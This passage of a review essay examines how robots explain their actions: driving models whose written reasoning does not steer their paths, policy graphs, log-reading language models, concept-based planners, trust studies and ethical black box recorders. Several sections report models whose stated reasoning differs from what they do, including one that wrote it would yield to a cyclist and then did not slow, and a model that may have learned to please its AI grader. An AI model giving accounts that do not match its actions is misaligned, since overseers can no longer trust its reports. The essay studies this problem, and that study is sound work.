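4. The robot carries out the batch, and the cycle starts again with a new picture.

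Other models leave out the second step and go straight from picture and instruction to movement, so they produce nothing that resembles a plan. Models that include the second step produce text before the robot moves, but unlike an agent program's trace, this text doesn't record the conditions that selected a plan.

Training does little to tie the text to the movement. According to Foutter and colleagues, developers typically train a reasoning model on annotated demonstrations and then reward it for results such as a more accurate path. The second stage leaves the steps of the reasoning largely unchecked. When a human annotator compared 200 outputs from a driving model before and after this stage, the model's paths had often improved even where its reasoning had stayed the same or got worse.

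### Does the written reasoning move the robot?

The most direct test is to change the text and see whether the movement changes. If someone overwrites "keep lane" with "turn right", a faithful model should turn right, and there should be no separate path from the camera image to the movement that could restore the original choice.

Driving models have done badly on this test. *CausalDriveBench* (2026) gave two models contradictory written reasoning about the same scene, prescribing emergency braking, a turn or hard acceleration. The planned path barely changed as long as the model had either the camera images or a record of the car's recent motion. The text had no measurable influence on Alpamayo 1.5 under any conditions, and it had a small influence on OpenREAD only when the images were removed. The paper concludes that these models produce their reasoning in parallel with the path, not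 as a step towards it.

*Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (2026) covers four driving models and adds a test in which the researchers edited the camera frames to remove an object the model had identified as relevant, then let the model write new reasoning and plan a new path. Some models respond more strongly than others to any change in the picture, so the researchers compared each response with the model's response to blanked cameras. They found weak links between reasoning and action, though the shortcomings differed from model to model.

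An investigator could run both tests on a hospital robot with a learned controller. They could replace "main corridor blocked, taking the back corridor" with "main corridor clear, going straight on" and see whether the robot still turned. They could also erase the trolley from the picture and see whether it still turned and still gave a trolley as the reason.

In some models the text does matter. When Trinh and colleagues gave DeepThinkVLA a wrong instruction but supplied the reasoning it would have written for the right one, its success rate was 47.8 percentage points higher than when it reasoned from the wrong instruction. In their simulated tasks, ten goals shared one scene, so the robot could identify its goal only from words. On a road, the images and the car's recent motion already determine most of what the car should do next, which may be why the text adds so little there. For a hospital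 robot, the text may matter more when it chooses a patient, which depends on words, than when it responds to a blocked corridor, which depends mostly on images.

Foutter and colleagues tried to train a driving model to reason more faithfully. They split its output into a scene description, a justification, a manoeuvre and a path, and trained a second model, Pinocchio, to check whether these agreed with one another and with the camera image. They then rewarded the driving model both for an accurate path and for outputs that Pinocchio judged consistent. On about 20,000 scenes from Germany, everything agreed in 61.4% of its outputs, compared with 43.4% for a version rewarded only for its path. Its path error was higher, but by less than 5%.

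This improvement warrants caution. Google's Gemini model supplied the labels that trained Pinocchio and graded the final outputs, so the driving model may partly have learned to produce outputs that Gemini rates highly. Foutter and colleagues also acknowledge that a model can write a perfectly consistent account while computing its path some other way.

They also edited 66 scenes to add dangers such as fires and falling cyclists. In 7.6% of these scenes, their model recognised the danger and responded to it for the reason it gave, compared with 4.6% for Alpamayo 1.5. The difference, which they describe as a 1.6-fold improvement, is about five scenes against three. In one scene, Alpamayo wrote that it would yield to a cyclist and then steered without slowing down.

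### Inferring intentions from behaviour

Since a robot's own account may be unreliable, some researchers ignore it and infer intentions from what the robot does. Gimenez-Abalos, Alvarez-Napagao and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Graphs and Intention*, build a policy graph by watching the robot many times, so they need no access to the controller. They reduce each situation to a few facts, such as "main corridor blocked, carrying medicine", then count how often the robot takes each action in that situation and record what happens next.

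A person then proposes a desire, which consists of an action and the situations in which it would be desirable, such as handing over the medicine at the right bedside. The robot's intention to fulfil the desire, from a given situation *s*, is the probability that it will go on to do so:

```
I(s) = sum over every path from s to a situation where the desire can be met:
         P(path) × P(the robot then performs the desired action)
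```

An algorithm works this out backwards, starting from the bedside and passing the probabilities back to earlier situations until they become negligible.

Suppose that on nights when the main corridor is blocked, the hospital robot takes the back corridor 90% of the time and otherwise waits. From the back corridor it completes 90% of its deliveries, and after waiting it completes 50%. The graph would give these values:

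| Situation | Intention to hand over the medicine |
|---|---|
| Stopped at the blocked corridor | 0.86 |
| In the back corridor | 0.90 |
| Waiting by the obstacle | 0.50 |

Someone who asks why the robot took the back corridor can see from the graph that this raised the chance of delivery from 0.86 to 0.90. Waiting would have lowered it to 0.50.

This test can explain less the more consistent the robot is. If the robot took the back corridor on *every* such night, its intention at the blocked corridor would already be 0.90, and the turn would not raise it. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues have a second test, which measures how likely an action is to lead to a situation at least as promising. The robot would pass, but the explanation would then be that the turn did not change its prospects.

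People may read too much into a low probability, so the method ignores any intention below a *commitment threshold*, C, which the user chooses. Two measures show the effect of that choice:

```
interpretability = P( the robot is in a situation where I(s) ≥ C )
reliability      = the average of I(s) over those situations,
                   weighted by how often the robot is in each one
```

With a low threshold C, the graph can explain most of what the robot does, but the robot will not fulfil many of the intentions attributed to it. Raising C makes the explanations more reliable but leaves more of the robot's behaviour unexplained. The reliability figure averages only values of C or more, so it can never fall below C, and a high figure may partly reflect the user's choice of a high threshold.

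Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues tested the method on Overcooked, a game in which two agents cook and serve onion soup, using 1,500 recorded episodes for each graph. In one situation, a trained agent was holding a dish in front of a finished pot. Its intention to serve was 0.505, just above the threshold of 0.5. With a threshold of 0.6, a user would have received no explanation. The value was low because the agent's partner was standing near the dishes and often took one, and the agent then tended to let the partner serve. The graph could also show how the agent would serve: scoop up the soup, move right, move down and deliver it.

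These explanations are faithful to the record of behaviour, because every probability comes from counted observations, but they may not be faithful to the controller. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues compute their reliability measure from the policy graph, so it estimates how often an intention should succeed, not whether the network was pursuing it. They accept that some agents may have no explicit intentions, but defend the attribution as useful. A stronger test would be to build a policy graph for an agent program and compare the inferred intentions with those in the program's trace.

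The result also depends on which facts the graph includes. If the graph for the hospital robot left out the time, it would merge the robot's cautious behaviour at night with its faster behaviour at noon, and describe neither accurately.

### Side effects again

Policy graphs also bring back the side-effect problem. Suppose the investigator proposes "drive past an occupied ward" as a desire. The robot does this on 90% of the nights when the main corridor is blocked, so its intention to do so is 0.90, higher than its intention to deliver the medicine. The method avoids this result only because investigators would not normally propose such a desire.

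*Towards Responsible AI* has a different test with a similar weakness. Under this test, an agent shows evidence of intending an outcome if no other available way of behaving would make that outcome more likely. Driving past the wards at full speed may well be the most likely way to wake someone, in which case a robot that was only in a hurry would show evidence of intending to wake people.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's question would separate the two cases: would the robot still have gone if the medicine were certain to arrive anyway? But observers can't answer it just by watching the robot. Marfil, Bustos and Bandera (2026), in *Causal-based approaches to explain and learn from self-extension*, explain why with Pearl and Mackenzie's ladder of causal reasoning. On the lowest rung, an observer only sees which events go together. On the second, someone intervenes and watches the effect, and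 on the third, they work out what would have happened if things had been different. A policy graph built from observation is on the lowest rung. But with a learned controller, engineers can often rerun the same network in a simulator. They could change its input to show that a nurse had already delivered the medicine, and see whether the simulated robot still set off past the wards.

Another weakness is that a single probability mixes what the robot is trying to do with what it is able to do. To separate the two, *Explaining Agent Intentions* (Montese, 2026) compares the intention with a *potential intention*, the highest probability the robot could reach if it chose every action to suit that desire. Suppose the hospital robot has only a 0.3 chance of delivering the medicine. If the potential is also 0.3, perhaps because the door is usually locked, the robot is doing all it can. If the potential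 is 0.9, it is probably doing something else instead.

This matters most for robots that pursue several goals at once. In Montese's example, a self-driving car is changing lanes and brakes when another vehicle cuts in. A good explanation would be that the car intended both to change lanes and to stay safe, and put safety first when the two conflicted. Montese has used policy graphs to explain driving in recorded city traffic, including cases where a car ignored a stop sign, but the work on priorities is still in progress. A later step would map which intentions help, hinder or don't affect each other. For the hospital robot, such a map could show that it regularly puts speed ahead of quiet.

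### Turning logs into explanations

Many robots combine learned parts with conventional software, and all of them write logs. A language model can read these logs and answer questions in ordinary English. *HEXAR* (Love, Gebellí and colleagues, 2026) describes several such systems. One of them, REFLECT, summarises the robot's plan, camera images and sounds, and prompts the language model differently depending on whether the robot failed at a subgoal.

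Such answers are fluent, but the language model may add things that never happened. In *Ontological grounding for sound and natural robot explanations via large language models*, Olivares-Alarcos, Ahsan and colleagues (2026) aim to prevent this by having the model rewrite statements from an *ontology*, a formal vocabulary with logical rules about how its terms relate. They tested the method on a robot arm that works with a person to inspect 12 metal computer parts.

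The system measures how long each run took, how many inspections it needed, and how often the robot was unsure and left a part for the person. For each measure, it then finds the narrowest range that contains at least 68% of past values. If all of a run's values fall within these ranges, the ontology classifies the run as typical. A separate algorithm retrieves the differences between two runs as accurate but stiff statements, which the language model shortens and simplifies. For example, the language model might report that one run took 28.20 units of time and was typical, while another took 40.35 and was atypical.

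Olivares-Alarcos and colleagues compared 18 runs in pairs, which gave 153 comparisons. At the highest level of detail, the language model cut the average text from 1,789 words to 132, and the shorter text scored much better on a standard readability formula. When they asked for an even shorter version, the model roughly halved the length again.

The test of accuracy was much weaker. It compared how often each word appeared in the original and in the new text. At the highest level of detail, the similarity was 0.79 on a scale from 0 to 1. But if the language model had swapped the names of the two runs throughout, so that the slow one became the fast one, the counts would have been the same. A better test would extract each claim from the new text and look it up in the ontology. Even from a perfect rewrite, a ward manager would learn only that the night of the detour was unusual, because the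 ontology stores comparisons between runs and not the reasons for the robot's choices.

### Sending each question to the right part

Love and colleagues tested accuracy more directly. Their system, HEXAR, has a separate explainer for each part of the robot and a selector that picks which one answers. They installed it on a TIAGo, a wheeled robot with an arm, which ran errands in a studio apartment. The navigation explainer uses a language model to read filtered logs. The explainer for asking people for help uses a causal model to work out what would have had to be different for the robot to succeed. The explainer for pizza recommendations uses LIME to find the ingredient that mattered most.

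If the plan was invalid or one of the robot's skills failed, the selector chooses the explainer for that part. Otherwise a language model picks an explainer to suit the question.

Love and colleagues set up 20 situations. In most of them, they caused a fault or awkward circumstance, for instance by putting obstacles in the robot's way or giving it an invalid plan. Three versions of each task and three questions about each version made 180 cases. They compared HEXAR with a single language model that read all the same information, and with a version of HEXAR that ran every explainer and merged the answers. Three members of the team graded the explanations without knowing which system had produced them.

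| | HEXAR | All explainers merged | Single language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the root cause | 97% | 92% | 73% |
| Included a false statement | 7% | 32% | 28% |
| Found the cause and said nothing false | 93% | 67% | 66% |
| Average time to answer | 1.7 seconds | 10.1 seconds | 7.9 seconds |

In one case, the robot couldn't move because it was plugged into its charger. HEXAR and the merged version both gave this reason, but the merged version added a false claim that the robot's plan had been wrong. An investigator could waste days following up that claim.

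The single language model did about as well as HEXAR on navigation and planning, where HEXAR also relied on a language model. It did worse on asking people for help, the most complicated skill, where HEXAR used the causal model.

This is a good test of truth because the researchers knew the cause of each fault in advance. But real incidents often have several causes, and in this version the selector chooses only one explainer. It also relies on parts to report their own failures. If the hospital robot's camera software mistook a reflection for a trolley with high confidence, it would report no failure. The selector would then probably send the question to the planner, and the nurse would be wrongly told that the main corridor was blocked.

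HEXAR also needs a robot with separate parts. In a robot that runs on one vision-language-action model, every step from camera to motor happens inside the same network, so a selector would have only one part to send the question to.

### Building the explanation into the controller

Another approach is to redesign the network so that its decisions pass through something people can read. *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars* (Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues, 2024) does this with CW-Net, a system MIT researchers developed with the self-driving car company Motional. *Nature* published the work in September 2026.

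CW-Net sits in the middle of the network that plans the car's path. It translates the network's internal summary of the scene into concepts such as "close to cyclist" and "approaching stopped vehicle". The last part of the planner has to use these concepts to choose a path, and the same concepts appear on a display:

```
sensors → internal summary → concepts → choice of path
                                │
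                                └─────→ driver's display
```

The developers trained CW-Net on 130 million labelled examples of driving scenes, according to MIT News' *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes*. They also trained it to imitate the original planner's decisions. In *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car*, Motional's Momchil Tomov (2026) reports that the team found a difference of less than 1% in driving capability between CW-Net and leading planners. Tomov also describes the road tests.

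Kenny and colleagues call the explanations *causally faithful* because the concepts on the display determine the path. This is a much stronger basis for an explanation than the written reasoning in *CausalDriveBench*, which the researchers could contradict without changing the path. The claim applies to CW-Net's own decisions. If engineers used CW-Net to explain the original planner, the explanation would hold only to the extent that CW-Net imitated that planner accurately.

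In one road test, the car kept stopping near a traffic cone. The safety driver blamed the cone, but the car still stopped after the researchers removed it. The display showed that the planner was responding to a stopped vehicle, but no vehicle was there. The display had correctly explained the planner's decision, and to fix the fault an engineer needed to know both what the planner was responding to and that it didn't exist.

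In another test, the car reliably stopped for a cyclist, but the display gave no sign that the planner was taking the cyclist into account. Later analysis showed that a separate emergency braking system had stopped the car. The planner had chosen a path that would have led to a collision. CW-Net couldn't explain the emergency braking because that system was outside the network CW-Net was built into, but the missing cyclist concept on the display alerted the driver to the problem.

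According to MIT News, the large training set lets CW-Net identify concepts accurately in a wide range of settings. But the traffic cone test shows that a concept can be active when nothing on the road matches it, so a safety driver should read the display as an account of the planner's decision, not a description of the road.

Somebody also has to choose the concepts. A hospital robot built this way might have the concept "corridor blocked" but not "people asleep nearby". An engineer could at least notice the omission by reading the list, just as they could spot a missing condition in an agent program.

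### Keeping agent programs for high-stakes decisions

Some researchers conclude that learned controllers shouldn't make important decisions without an explicit layer of reasoning. Marfil and colleagues argue that deep learning alone can't supply reasons, because the reasons in a black-box model are not accessible, and that robots need an architecture based on deeper reasoning. The driving tests support the claim about deep learning, at least for explanations that a model writes about itself. HEXAR's results also favour robots with separate parts, since the explainers could use the signals between the parts.

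Engineers can also prove in advance that an agent program will never choose the back corridor unless it believes the main one is blocked, which none of these methods allows. A policy graph can show only that the robot hasn't broken this rule so far, and can't be used to reason about actions nobody has observed.

Explicit reasoning also has gaps. Marfil and colleagues list nine typical ways of representing a robot's knowledge so that the robot can explain itself. They place only three, including one that explains black-box models, on the top rung of the causal ladder, where a robot can answer "what if you had acted differently?"

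Those who favour learned controllers point to their abilities. Trinh and colleagues note that training on the internet gives a robot a grasp of objects and instructions that no collection of robot demonstrations could supply. Nobody has to foresee each situation and write a plan for it. They also cite earlier work by Zawalski and colleagues, in which a robot's success on the hardest tasks rose from 32% to 80% when people corrected its written reasoning. So at least some learned controllers can be both capable and open to correction. CW-Net suggests that adding a readable stage need not reduce performance much.

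The evidence on performance is unclear. Love and colleagues cite 2023 work by Gervet and colleagues in which end-to-end learning found objects well in simulation but did worse than modular systems in real buildings. That work predates the current generation of models. A fair comparison would have an agent program and a recent learned controller make the same deliveries in the same hospital, but none of these studies does this.

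For now, the case for an agent program is strongest where people can list the dangerous choices in advance. A hospital can write a rule that its robot must not pass occupied wards at night unless the medicine is urgent. Leaving this decision to a network would be reckless, because the explanations it produces may have no effect on how the robot moves. A learned controller is better for steering round a trolley or picking up an unfamiliar medicine bottle, because nobody could write rules for every case.

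A robot can combine the two, with the agent program deciding whether to enter the corridor and the learned controller driving along it. The agent program would probably still depend on a network to detect whether anyone was asleep. The hospital would have to test that network especially carefully, because a rule about sleeping patients has no effect when the network fails to detect them.

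## Do explanations help people judge a robot?

To test a network that detects sleeping patients, a hospital can count the network's mistakes. An explanation is harder to test, because even an accurate one may not help a nurse judge the robot. Researchers have therefore shown explanations to people and recorded what changed. Many of these experiments measured how much people trusted the robot or liked the explanation, but a hospital needs to know whether the explanation helps nurses judge the robot better.

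### What to measure

Suppose the hospital robot starts explaining its detours, and a nurse who used to approve 80% of them now approves 95%. The nurse trusts the robot more. But if approval rose as much for needless detours as for necessary ones, the explanations haven't made the nurse better at telling them apart.

*Toward an Interaction-Centered Approach to Robot Trustworthiness* (2025) separates trust, which is a person's attitude, from trustworthiness, which is the set of qualities that make a robot worth trusting. People can trust a robot too much or too little. *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* (2026) recommends matching people's trust to the robot's trustworthiness instead of maximizing it. Designers can reduce excessive trust by revealing when the robot is likely to fail, and raise trust that is too low by demonstrating what it can do.

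Experimenters can also test whether people understand the robot, for instance by asking them to predict its next action, and whether they can identify who was at fault when something went wrong. People may be very happy with the explanation and still do badly on both tests.

*Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026) notes that much earlier work on explainable AI examined whether explanations increase trust, perceived usefulness or satisfaction. For example, *Navigation Explainability for Object Avoidance with LLMs for Assistive Robots* (2026) reports that people who were more satisfied with a robot's explanations also trusted it more, whichever of three kinds of explanation they received. This correlation is hard to interpret, because people who like a robot may rate everything about it highly. It also doesn't show whether the robot deserved their trust.

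### Pancakes and rescue drones

Winikoff tested the explanations that his algorithm produces from goal-plan trees. He recruited adults through Prolific, a website for finding study participants, and randomly assigned them to receive no explanations, full explanations or contrastive explanations, which keep only the reasons for choosing the action over a particular alternative. Everyone read three scenarios about a robot making pancakes and three about a search-and-rescue drone. In one pancake scenario, the robot has no mixer and mixes the ingredients by hand. The full explanation was that it wanted to make pancake mix, wanted to make pancakes and did not have a mixer. The contrastive explanation mentioned only the missing mixer.

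Winikoff received 161 responses and analysed 104. He excluded 12 people who failed both of the survey's attention checks, 18 who failed one, and 27 whose answers about trust were inconsistent. The survey asked one question about trust after each scenario and a longer set after each system, and these 27 people's two scores differed by at least two points out of ten. The exclusions are reasonable, but the last one removed a fifth of the remaining participants based on answers they gave after seeing the explanations. If one type of explanation made people answer less consistently, excluding them could have skewed the comparison.

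The median trust scores, out of five, were:

| | No explanation | Full explanation | Contrastive explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pancake robot | 3.33 | 3.0 or 3.17 | 3.5 |
| Rescue drone | 3.5 | 3.17 or 3.0 | 3.67 |

Winikoff's paper gives a median for full explanations for each of the two systems but swaps them between passages, so it is unclear which median belongs to which system. Either way, full explanations had the lowest median for both systems. Trust was significantly higher with contrastive explanations than with full ones, but neither differed significantly from no explanation.

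Participants also said whether they believed the system had done what it should. In two scenarios, one where the robot flipped a pancake with a spatula and one where the drone went to recharge its low battery, people who had read a full explanation were significantly less likely to believe this than people who had read none. Both systems were behaving correctly, so people who had read the full explanation judged them less accurately. Lower confidence might have been an improvement if the robot had been faulty, but the experiment included no faulty behaviour, so it can't show whether explanations help people notice it.

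People's preferences did not predict these effects well. When Winikoff showed people both explanations side by side, they preferred the contrastive one in the first two scenarios and the full one in the next two, and had no significant preference in the last two. The groups also rated the quality and level of detail of their explanations similarly.

The evidence on understanding is weak. Participants rated their own understanding, and the contrastive group's ratings were significantly higher in only one of six scenarios (p = 0.041). If explanations made no difference, six independent tests would produce at least one result like this about a quarter of the time.

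Winikoff suspects that the full explanations were too long or complex, but their wording may also have been a problem. In the last two drone scenarios, the drone was delivering supplies, but the full explanation included "I have a task to guide the first responder", which the contrastive explanation left out. An attentive reader could reasonably have trusted the drone less because of this apparent mistake, so the pancake robot gives a fairer comparison.

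### When to explain

If an unnecessary explanation can reduce trust in a robot that is working properly, the robot should be selective about when it explains itself. Wang, Calandra and Klös (2025), in *Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots*, asked 33 students, doctoral researchers and faculty members about a robot that helps in a kitchen. Participants saw a picture of the kitchen and read descriptions of the robot doing something unexpected. In one, someone asks the robot to put the used cups in the dishwasher. The robot is closer to the table with the cups than to the dishwasher, but it goes to the dishwasher first and opens the door.

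The more an action surprised people, the more likely they were to want an explanation. Each extra point on a five-point scale of surprise multiplied the odds of wanting one by 3.3. For someone with a 50% chance of wanting an explanation, one more point of surprise would raise that chance to about 77%. This estimate came from 120 responses, but each person gave several, so it is less certain than if 120 different people had responded.

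Participants also rated how useful they found six kinds of explanation, from 1 to 5:

| What the explanation contained | Average usefulness |
|---|---|
| The key facts behind the action | 4.38 |
| The key facts and a redundant later action | 4.06 |
| Many of the robot's current beliefs | 3.88 |
| Many of the robot's current intentions | 3.34 |
| The high-level goal | 1.59 |
| The action itself | 1.53 |

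The low score for goals is surprising, because people often explain behaviour by its purpose. *People attribute purpose to autonomous vehicles when explaining their behavior* (2025) found in two surveys about self-driving cars that participants considered explanations by purpose significantly better than counterfactual ones. The results probably differ because the person in the kitchen had given the order and already knew the goal. A nurse who sent for medicine learns nothing from "I am delivering medicine", but a patient who meets the robot in the back corridor might learn something from it.

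Wang and colleagues turned their findings into a rule for deciding when to explain. For each action, the robot keeps a list of the actions a person would expect to come next:

```
for each action a in a plan, and the action b that follows it:
    if b is not in expected(a):
        explain b
        add b to expected(a)
```

Designers can fill the lists in advance with pairs that usually go together, such as opening a door and going through it. They can also keep separate lists for different users, since someone who walks in later will have different expectations than the person who gave the order. When the rule flags an action, a second algorithm searches the current plan, and the larger plans that contain it, for the conditions that led to the action. It then adds the steps the robot will take to change one of those conditions. In the kitchen, the robot could say that it is going to the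 dishwasher because the door is closed and it needs to open it.

The timing rule is simple enough to add to an existing agent program, and Wang and colleagues did so in Jason, a platform for programming such agents. They didn't test whether people found the resulting explanations well timed. As written, the algorithm compares neighbouring actions within one plan, so it would miss a surprise caused by switching plans, such as the hospital robot's switch at the blocked corridor. It also treats an action as expected once the robot has explained it, so if the robot told a nurse at noon why it was using the back corridor, it wouldn't explain itself when it used the corridor again at two in the morning.

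### Who broke the rules?

In research on self-driving cars, Daniel Omeiza and colleagues tested whether explanations help people assign accountability. *Towards Accountability*, by Omeiza, Webb and colleagues, first reported the experiment, and Omeiza's *Providing and Assessing Intelligible Explanations in Autonomous Driving* (2022) describes it in full. The 101 participants, all living in the United Kingdom, looked at sequences of drawings showing a self-driving car in 24 situations, including collisions, near misses and encounters with emergency vehicles. The cars drove on the right and followed some invented road signs, so that experienced drivers would have less of an advantage.

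Each participant read one type of explanation throughout: only what the car was doing ("what"), the reasons for it ("why"), why the car hadn't done something else ("why not"), or what would happen if it did ("what if"). Participants then took a 30-question quiz about driving situations, with no explanations provided, and rated the explanations they had read.

| Explanation | Average quiz score, out of 30 | Average rating, out of 5 |
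|---|---|---|
| Why not | 20.2 | 3.34 |
| Why | 17.8 | 3.83 |
| What | 16.1 | 2.83 |
| What if | 15.5 | 3.25 |

People rated "why" explanations highest but learned most from contrastive "why not" explanations. Ten of the quiz questions asked which road users had or hadn't broken the rules, and the "why not" group did significantly better on these than every other group.

According to Winikoff, this research found that contrastive explanations helped people assign accountability for a collision or near miss, but did not significantly improve understanding compared with "why" explanations. The thesis's results are more mixed. The "why not" group did significantly better than the "why" group at predicting the car's next action, which tests understanding better than asking people whether they understand. But the "why" group scored highest on questions about which statement best fitted a scene.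 The type of explanation significantly affected quiz scores for collisions and emergencies, but not for near misses.

The "why not" explanations may have helped because they stated road rules, rather than because they drew a contrast. Omeiza wrote the explanations from templates, and the "why not" template for collisions and near misses required an emphatic statement of the relevant road rule. The "what" and "what if" templates included no rules. It isn't surprising that people who had read the rules were better at spotting who broke them. An explanation that includes the relevant rule would still be useful in practice, though knowing who broke a rule isn't enough to decide who is to blame.

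Participants' trust in self-driving cars mostly fell during the study, and the change was unrelated to their quiz scores. Unlike Winikoff's robots, the car in these drawings sometimes crashed. One participant noted that it mostly obeyed the rules but had still been in collisions. That person may have been right to trust such cars less.

### Robots that fail in front of people

In *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)*, Tabatabaei, Kostakos and Johal (2026) had people work beside a robot rather than read about a crash. In a Melbourne laboratory, 54 people each solved picture puzzles with a one-armed TIAGo robot, taking turns with it to place pieces. In three of the six puzzles, the researchers made the robot fail. It froze for 15 seconds, put a piece in the wrong place, or failed to grip a piece and carried on as if it were holding it.

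Each participant saw the robot react to failure in three ways. In one, it said nothing. In another, it admitted that "something might have gone wrong" and asked the person to fix anything that needed fixing. In the third, it apologised and said exactly what had happened, for instance that it hadn't fully closed its gripper. After a misplaced piece or a failed grip, it also corrected the error.

For those two failures, people trusted the robot significantly more after either admission than after silence. Trust did not differ significantly between the vague admission and the specific explanation, even though the specific one came with a repair. With 54 participants, the study could have missed a small difference, but the detail doesn't seem to have mattered much. After the robot froze, none of the reactions made a significant difference to trust, perhaps because the robot had already started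 moving again.

Some of the extra trust was deserved, because a robot that notices its failures is safer to work with than one that doesn't, as in the roadmap's comparison of two systems for locating a vehicle. But Tabatabaei and colleagues asked participants how reliable, consistent, competent and skilled the robot seemed, and the vague admission didn't make it any better at gripping things. Participants may have rated it more highly because it seemed polite.

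A more practical measure is whether an explanation helps someone fix the failure. Khanna, Yadollahi and colleagues (2023), in *Effects of Explanation Strategies to Resolve Failures in Human-Robot Collaboration*, had people work with a robot to fill a shelf, and the robot sometimes needed their help. The robot's explanations varied in how much they included about the failed action, its cause and what had happened before. Whether people resolved a failure depended on its type as well as the level of explanation. This suggests that no single level of detail will suit every failure on a hospital ward.

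People also revise their opinion of a robot as they watch it work. In *Impact of Different Failures on a Robot's Perceived Reliability*, Violette, Wu and colleagues (2026) showed people videos of a robot picking up and placing objects, and had them bet money on the robot or on a coin toss. After a failure, later successes restored the robot's perceived reliability without any apology or explanation. *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025) found that successes and failures influenced trust most, and that the robot's expressions partly repaired trust.

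Bets are a good measure because misjudging the robot costs people money. Researchers could test explanations by having people bet on reliable and unreliable robots, with and without explanations. If explanations improve judgement, people should bet more on the reliable robots and less on the unreliable ones when they have explanations.

### What people hear in "I want"

Explanations from agent programs refer to beliefs, goals and intentions, and people seem to expect such explanations from robots. In *The Influence of Human-like Appearance on Expected Robot Explanations*, Kopecka and Such (2025) showed 180 people in the United Kingdom a picture of one of three robots. Toyota's Human Support Robot looks like a machine with an arm, Nao looks like a small humanoid, and Nadine looks very much like a woman. Participants read that the robot did household chores, then wrote the explanations they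 would expect it to give for ten actions.

Kopecka and Such counted an explanation as human-like if it implied that the robot could think, perceive, want, feel or choose. Human-like explanations made up 64% of those given for the Toyota robot, 72% for Nao and 74% for Nadine. The correlation with the robot's appearance was statistically significant but weak, at 0.18. People were more likely to mention sensors or scanning when explaining what the Toyota robot did. They mentioned the user's instructions less often for the more human-like robots.

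Kopecka and Such counted "The fridge was empty" as human-like because it implies perception, and "To keep the plant healthy" because it implies a desire, so these percentages don't show that most people think household robots have minds. Of the 1,800 answers, only four mentioned feelings and two mentioned a choice between alternatives. The study also used only one picture for each level of human likeness, so other differences between the robots could have affected the results. The explanations people expect may also not be the ones they find most useful.

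Familiar words could lead people to overrate the machine. If the hospital robot says "I wanted to deliver the medicine quickly", it may be accurately reporting a goal in its program. But a person who wanted to deliver medicine would normally also want patients to sleep, and the nurse may assume that the robot does too. *Robot Mindreading and the Problem of Trust* (2020) warns researchers against taking a general theory of how people read human minds and adapting it to robots. So the nurse may not make this assumption, but designers shouldn't count on that.

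Kopecka and Such suggest using less human-like explanations when people might overestimate a robot's abilities, but they did not test this. Researchers could test it by giving participants the same facts in one of two wordings, "I want to deliver the medicine" or "my current task is to deliver the medicine", and then asking them whether the robot would notice a sleeping patient.

People can overestimate a robot before it explains itself. Arnold, Kasenberg and Scheutz (2021), in *Explaining in Time*, describe a robot that patrolled a boardwalk near Los Angeles and told people not to litter. When a fight broke out nearby, a bystander pressed its buttons to call the police, but the buttons didn't do that, and the robot kept patrolling. Arnold and colleagues argue that a robot's explanations must accurately represent how it works and what it is for, not just reassure people. In the hospital,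 an accurate explanation might include "I do not check whether patients are asleep", which is less comforting than "I wanted to help" but much more useful to the nurse.

Even accurate explanations can encourage too much trust. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) cites an experiment in which people took the presence of an explanation as a general sign of competence, without judging its content. It also cites a neuroradiology study in which detailed, fluent explanations from GPT-4 led people to defer to it even when its recommendations were wrong. Winikoff's full explanations had the opposite effect, lowering confidence in systems that were right. Both effects could arise if people respond more to how an explanation sounds than to whether its reasons are good.

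*Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* recommends making people check a recommendation before they accept it, for example by asking them why it might be wrong. A dispatcher could check an occasional request to use the back corridor this way, but probably not requests from forty robots at once.

Excessive trust may also build up slowly. *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* raises this concern mainly about users who have had many routine interactions with a robot, and notes that single-session studies can't detect the problem. Winikoff's survey and the Melbourne puzzles each took a single session. A nurse who has watched the hospital robot make 500 uneventful deliveries may pay little attention to its explanation for the next one. The paper proposes structured first sessions in which people experience a robot's limits before using it unsupervised. In a hospital, the session could include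 a polished floor whose reflection the robot mistakes for an obstacle, so that new staff hear it confidently report something that isn't there.

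## What must robots record and disclose?

By the time an investigator reaches the hospital, the porters have cleared the main corridor and the nurse may not remember exactly what the robot announced. The investigator therefore depends on the robot's records, and on whether anyone has to hand them over. As of late 2026, a voluntary engineering standard calls for the reasons behind a robot's decisions, while the law mostly requires data.

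### What an investigator needs

In *Robot Accident Investigation*, Winfield, Winkle and colleagues (2020) borrow their method from industries such as aviation. Investigators ask what happened, why, and what changes would prevent it happening again. They then draw a graph of causes and test each link by asking whether the later event would have happened without the earlier one. The graph can include things that should have happened but didn't.

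In their invented example, an elderly woman called Rose falls in her kitchen, and her care robot fails to raise the alarm. A paramedic sees it wandering, apparently aimlessly. The robot's record has no entry for the fall, but it shows that the robot kept losing its connection to the sensors in Rose's home and had asked aloud for help, a request Rose probably didn't understand. The record also contains faulty sensor data, but the investigators find the likely cause of the faults only by interviewing the cleaner, who wiped the robot with disinfectant every week. They recommend a backup connection, and that the robot report such faults to an engineer instead of to Rose.

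In aviation, investigators may use the information from a major accident inquiry only to improve safety, not to punish people or support legal claims. Safety teams inside companies follow a similar rule so that staff will speak openly. This complicates the argument that better records make it easier to hold someone responsible. The engineer who wrote the hospital robot's corridor rule might explain it frankly only if the explanation can't be used in court, so a hospital may need separate inquiries for safety and blame.

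### The ethical black box

In 2017 Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka proposed that robots carry an "ethical black box", the equivalent of an aircraft's flight data recorder. Winfield says in UWE Bristol's *Robots. What could possibly go wrong?* that the law should require one. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) recommends that the box also store the internal states of any component that does ethical reasoning, so that an investigator can find out why the robot made a wrong decision.

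Winfield, van Maris and colleagues (2022), in *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots*, set out a draft standard for the recorder. It stores time-stamped entries and overwrites the oldest when it is full. An entry for the detour might look like this, in simplified form:

```
RD                                                   robot data record
botT  02:10:04:000                                   robot's clock
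batL  071                                            battery level
decC  0017:took back corridor, main one blocked      decision and reason
chkS  AF5679FC                                       checksum
```

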